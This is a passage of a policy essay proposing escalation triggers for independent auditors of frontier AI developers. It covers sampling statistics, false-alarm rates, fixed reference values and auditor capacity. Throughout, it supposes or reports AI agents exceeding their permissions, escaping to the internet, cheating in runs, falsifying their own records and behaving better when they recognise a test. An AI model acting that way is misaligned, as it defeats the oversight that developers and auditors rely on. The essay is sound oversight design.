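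Specific claims suit an escalation rule because one counterexample can disprove them. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, one claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A rule could oblige OpenAI to open the underlying records after one confirmed attempt. But a problem that no claim covers wouldn't trigger escalation.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* (October 2026) proposes a three-part assessment. Evaluators would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. They would also assess whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. All of this could form part of routine inspection. METR has already tried a periodic check of Anthropic, Google, Meta and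 OpenAI, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

An earlier METR proposal, dated 28 July, is closer to an escalation trigger. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review these investigations, and could run the models involved and analyse the training data. Because severity triggers an in-depth investigation, whoever classifies the incidents controls when one happens.

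Developers can also audit themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies' internal teams first assess a model's capabilities and then the protections against misuse or failure. Outside assessors can support both stages "where appropriate", which leaves the trigger to the company's judgement. Some companies have an internal audit department that is somewhat independent of the product teams. Brundage and colleagues don't consider that independent enough for credible assurance, which seems right. But internal auditors could still be useful for noticing that a trigger has fired, because only OpenAI's own staff could see the alert of 27 June.

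### A threshold at 2 and a reading of 1.97

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows why an escalation rule must specify in advance whose reading counts. One of the company's early-warning thresholds concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the public version of the report that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

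In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI).

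A reading of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's capabilities were growing was also about 2, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. Measurements this uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide whether the threshold was crossed. A wrong decision matters less if crossing the threshold only triggers a closer inspection, because a mistake then wastes some weeks of work.

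METR (2024) made a similar point two years earlier. It argued that when an evaluation reaches a threshold of concern, the right response will often be to delay the activity and develop more thorough tests before taking expensive protective measures. METR also warned that a developer that writes new tests after crossing a threshold will be under pressure to design them to produce the result it wants.

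### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an untested illustration, and its numbers are starting points. It would need a statute or a binding contract behind it, because the legal powers and agreements in place at the end of 2026 don't go this far.

A team of embedded evaluators works at each developer. An independent board appoints the teams, keeps the reference values and hears appeals. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body that would set standards for AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

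Routine inspection takes place every quarter, and also before a developer first uses a new model internally. The auditors:

- read a random sample of 300 agent runs
- compare the developer's incident log with network records that agents can't alter
- plant examples of misbehaviour to see whether the developer's monitors catch them
- calculate ten indicators

The planted examples have a precedent. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

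The indicators might include breaches of an agent's permissions per million actions, the share of sampled runs in which an agent cheats, and the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch. Each of the kinds of trigger that inspectors use elsewhere also has a place:

| Kind of trigger | Condition | What it opens to the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen on site | Auditors find a serious incident that the developer's log leaves out | All records and internal messages of the team concerned |
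| Count | Three breaches of agents' permissions in 90 days, even if no agent leaves the company's systems | The three cases together, and the training records of the models involved |
| Score | An indicator is more than 50% worse than its fixed reference, and fresh data confirm it | Larger samples, and every model version since the reference date |
| Single event | An agent reaches the internet or someone else's system without permission | The model itself, its training data and the staff responsible; tests of that kind stop |
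| Elapsed time | A serious incident still has no accepted explanation after 30 days | The training runs that might explain it |
| Judgement | Two auditors sign a statement of a concern that no other trigger covers | Two weeks of access to the area they name |

All of these triggers are mandatory. When auditors report that a condition has been met, the board opens a deeper inspection and the developer must give access within two working days. If the auditors and the developer calculate an indicator differently, the auditors' figure counts. The judgement trigger would have suited the inspector at Davis-Besse who saw the red-brown deposits. It also requires a second person, so the decision depends less on whether one auditor is too suspicious or too trusting.

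The routine inspection is close to AAL-2. A deeper inspection gives auditors something like AAL-3 access, but only to one area and for a limited time. That makes it more practical than AAL-3 for a whole company, though some of the monitoring tools may not be ready.

A developer can appeal by arguing that the condition wasn't met or that a particular record is irrelevant. The board has ten working days to decide. Inspectors continue working in the meantime, as MSHA does in coal mines, but leave the disputed records sealed. Disputing everything could delay them by two weeks at most. If the developer loses its appeal and still refuses access, the auditors publish the refusal and draw an adverse conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues recommend when a company withholds access without adequate justification.

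Suppose a developer's AI agents exceed their permissions on 3 March, 20 April and 12 May. The third breach comes 70 days after the first, so the trigger fires and auditors have access by 14 May. The developer appeals, arguing that a staff member had granted the April permissions by mistake. If the board agrees, the count falls to two and the inspection stops, but the auditors' existing findings stand.

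If six weeks of deeper inspection produce no finding, routine inspection resumes and the board records a false alarm. If there is a finding, routine inspection resumes only after the developer has explained the cause, the auditors have tested the repair, and the indicators involved have stayed within their limits for two quarters. The developer can't end the deeper inspection by releasing a new model or stopping work on the old one.

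### A reference that moves with the model

Developers often compare a new model with the one before it. A rule that allows each release to be up to 50% worse than the last can miss a large decline that builds up over several releases. The table assumes that agents start at 10 breaches per 1,000 runs and that this rate rises by 20% with every release.

| Release | Breaches per 1,000 runs | Against the previous release | Against the fixed reference |
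|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10.0 | | |
| 1 | 12.0 | 20% worse | 20% worse |
| 2 | 14.4 | 20% worse | 44% worse |
| 3 | 17.3 | 20% worse | 73% worse: alarm |
| 4 | 20.7 | 20% worse | 107% worse |
| 5 | 24.9 | 20% worse | 149% worse |

After five releases, the rate is 2.5 times its starting value, but comparing each release with the previous one has never triggered an alarm. Comparing each release with the fixed reference triggers one at the third release. With increases of 49% per release, the rate could reach more than seven times its starting value after five releases without triggering an alarm in the release-to-release comparison.

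A fixed reference is hard to maintain because tests go out of date, and results on a new test aren't comparable with results on the old one. The auditors can convert the reference by running both tests on the same model. If the model cheats in 4% of runs on the old test and 10% on the new one, a reference of 2% on the old test becomes 5% on the new one. This assumes that the ratio between the two tests is the same for other models, which may not be true, so frequent changes of test would gradually make the reference less reliable.

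Comparing each developer only with its own past would set a lenient standard for a developer that starts with a poor record, so the board should also set a ceiling that is the same for every developer.

The table also assumes that auditors know the true rates. With 300 runs and a true rate of 10 per 1,000, they would expect three breaches, and five or more would look more than 50% worse. They would find five or more 18% of the time even if nothing had changed, and only 59% of the time at the third release. With 10,000 runs, false alarms almost disappear and the third release triggers an alarm about 96% of the time. The score trigger therefore needs automated counts over many runs. The 300 runs that people read are better for finding new kinds of problem.

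### What a sample of 300 runs can find

Suppose that a serious fault occurs once in 1,000 agent runs. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one example is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%

Auditors who read a sample of 300 runs would miss the fault about three times in four. They would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Four quarterly samples of 300 would give a 70% chance over a year, if the fault lasted that long. If readers recognised the fault in only 70% of the runs where it appeared, the chance of catching it in one sample would fall from 26% to 19%.

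For the same reason, a clean sample is weak evidence that faults are rare. If an audit finds no faults in 300 runs, the true fault rate could still be almost 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company whose agents do a million runs a month could therefore have nearly 10,000 faulty runs each month.

Auditors could improve their chance of seeing the fault by using the developer's monitors to choose some of the runs. Suppose the monitors flag 5% of runs and these contain 80% of the faults. If the auditors draw 150 runs from the flagged group and 150 at random from all runs, their chance of seeing the fault rises to about 92%. They should keep the random half because it would let them find faults the monitors never flag.

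### False alarms across many indicators

Checking ten indicators at each of eight developers every quarter means 320 tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 16 needless escalations a year. A 0.5% chance would reduce that to about 1.6.

Sixteen inspections of six weeks each would take 96 weeks of a team's time, enough to keep two teams busy all year on problems that don't exist. But a stricter threshold also misses more. Suppose a developer normally has ten incidents a quarter and the rate doubles to 20:

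| Threshold | False alarm in a quarter at the normal rate | Alarm in a quarter after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 16 incidents | 4.9% | 84% |
| 20 incidents | 0.35% | 53% |
| 16 incidents in each of two quarters | 0.24% | 71% |

Requiring confirmation from a second quarter gives fewer false alarms than the stricter threshold and catches more real declines. It also delays detection by three months, but for indicators based on samples, the auditors could draw a second sample within days, which is why the illustrative rule requires fresh data. Serious single events shouldn't wait for confirmation. A CUSUM chart is another way to combine several quarters, and is especially useful when a rise is too small to cross the threshold in any one of them.

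These figures assume that incidents occur independently. In practice, a single change to a training run could affect several indicators and set off a cluster of alarms. The board should then open one inspection for the whole cluster instead of one for each alarm.

The same arithmetic supports requiring two good quarters before de-escalation. If the true rate were still 20, a single quarter would have fewer than 16 incidents by chance about 16% of the time, and two in a row would only 2.4% of the time.

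### Counting incidents when use is growing

Suppose a developer reports 10 incidents in one quarter and 20 in the same quarter a year later. If its agents did one million runs in the earlier quarter and four million in the later one, the rate fell from 10 per million to 5. A trigger based on the count would fire even though the agents had become more reliable. If use had stayed the same, the rate would have doubled.

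A fixed count is also easier to reach as use grows. Suppose that agents breach their permissions once in a million runs and the trigger is three breaches in 90 days. With a million runs in 90 days, the trigger fires 8% of the time. With four million it fires 76% of the time, and with ten million almost always. The board would have to raise the threshold as use grew, but less than proportionally. At four million runs, a proportional threshold of 12 would almost never fire, while a threshold of eight would fire about 5% of the time.

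If the denominator is the number of runs, a company could halve its rate by adding a million trivial runs. Counting actions or hours of agent work instead would make this harder, and the board should fix the definition before it sees the figures. Rates also aren't enough when the harm is serious, because the owner of a hacked database is no better off if the developer's other four million runs went well. The single-event trigger therefore has no denominator.

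### How AI developers differ from reactors and ships

The Paris MoU can set its black list using thousands of inspections a year. AI auditors would have perhaps eight developers and almost no history. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% means one false alarm every 200 quarters. Observing that many quarters would take 50 years with one developer and more than six with eight, by which time the models and the tests would have changed. The first thresholds would therefore be policy choices. To avoid the problem METR described in 2024, the board should revise them on fixed dates and never because one has just been crossed.

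Models also change faster than auditors work. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that Anthropic supplied the internal data for METR's study over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR published its opinion of the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. By then it had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A finding about one model may arrive after the company has replaced it, which is a reason to inspect what carries over to the next model, such as the training methods, the monitoring and how staff respond to alerts. Brundage and colleagues also recommend auditing the company as a whole, and warn that an audit of a well-behaved flagship model can miss a riskier internal one.

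Unlike a reactor, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Redwood Research argues that a clean alignment assessment is reassuring only if the tests would reliably have caught a misaligned model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before testing, and the tests never flag an aligned model. If the tests detect 90% of misaligned models, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1%. If they detect only 30%, it reduces the chance to about 7%, which gives little reassurance.

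A May 2026 article listed in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that, for this reason, evaluators need to examine models' inner workings. An escalation rule can also rely less on tests and more on records of what agents did in ordinary internal use. If monitors start catching fewer of the planted examples, auditors should treat that as an alarm in itself, because every indicator that depends on the monitors has become less reliable. In that case, a lower rate of detected cheating would not justify de-escalation.

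Much of the data would still come from the developer, just as coal mine operators report their own injuries, and agents can also falsify their own records. In October, METR called for companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Independent network records help, but they show only that an agent made a connection, not why.

Trade secrets make it harder for outsiders to check the auditors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They published a table of which evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said in a post reproduced in ETV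 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

His second reason deserves some weight, because publishing a recipe for faster AI could increase the risk that METR was studying. That is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a board bound to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that directors and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, and the public a summary the auditor has confirmed is fair. Under the illustrative rule, the board could check whether a trigger had fired without anyone publishing how the models were trained.

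There may also be too few qualified auditors. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

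Krell is probably right that six people can't examine everything. That is also the best argument for escalation, which lets a small team read samples most of the time and concentrate its effort when a trigger is met. But six people at each of eight developers makes 48 auditors, before any deeper inspection. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and combining specialist firms under a lead auditor.

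Large consultancies could also supply staff, but their independence would be harder to protect. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, which Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. If the board appointed the auditors, it could exclude firms with these ties.

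### Objections to the rule

Cost is the easiest objection to put in numbers. If a deeper inspection costs $1 million, roughly the starting price of an AAL-2 audit, 16 needless inspections a year would cost $16 million, or $2 million per developer. That is 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that California's SB 53 treats as a large developer. Delay could cost much more than the fees. The illustrative rule limits delay by letting most triggers open records without stopping work. Only an escape stops tests, and it stops only tests of the same kind.

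Leaks are a more serious worry, since auditors would see unreleased models and their weaknesses. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident gave attackers access to sensitive information. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own machines and premises. Escalation also exposes less than permanent full access would, because sensitive records stay closed until a trigger is met. But a developer with many triggers open at once would lose most of that protection.

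The rule might also discourage developers from looking for problems. According to *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, PulseAugur's summary of a METR post, METR has acknowledged that disclosure requirements can give companies a reason to avoid discovering risks. The NRC faced the same problem and decided not to count White findings that operators identify themselves. Making the same exception for an AI agent's escape would be a mistake, because an honest report doesn't explain why the agent escaped.

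A better approach is to make developers worse off for concealing an incident than for reporting it. Suppose a reported incident delays a developer by two weeks, and a concealed one delays it by ten weeks if auditors discover it. Hiding the incident then shortens the expected delay unless the chance of discovery is at least 20%. Auditors can't reach that chance for a single incident by reading runs at random, since a sample of 300 from a million has a 0.03% chance of including it. To deter concealment, they would have to rely on network records, the victims and employees who are free to talk to them, so OpenAI's restrictions on staff contact are more damaging than they may appear.

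None of these replies addresses the objection about false precision. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". No settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the alignment tests. A precise limit on a doubtful indicator could make a company look safe because it stays just under the limit, at 49%.

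She is right about the state of the science, and that is a strong reason not to use such numbers to declare a model safe. It is a weaker reason not to use them to decide where auditors should look, because the trigger fires on a change in behaviour and inspectors then work out what the change means. Even so, an indicator unconnected to any real danger would misdirect scarce auditors. The board could test for this by recording what each deeper inspection found and dropping indicators whose alarms uncovered no problems. It would also need to inspect some areas where no trigger had fired, because the record of alarms doesn't include what the indicators missed.
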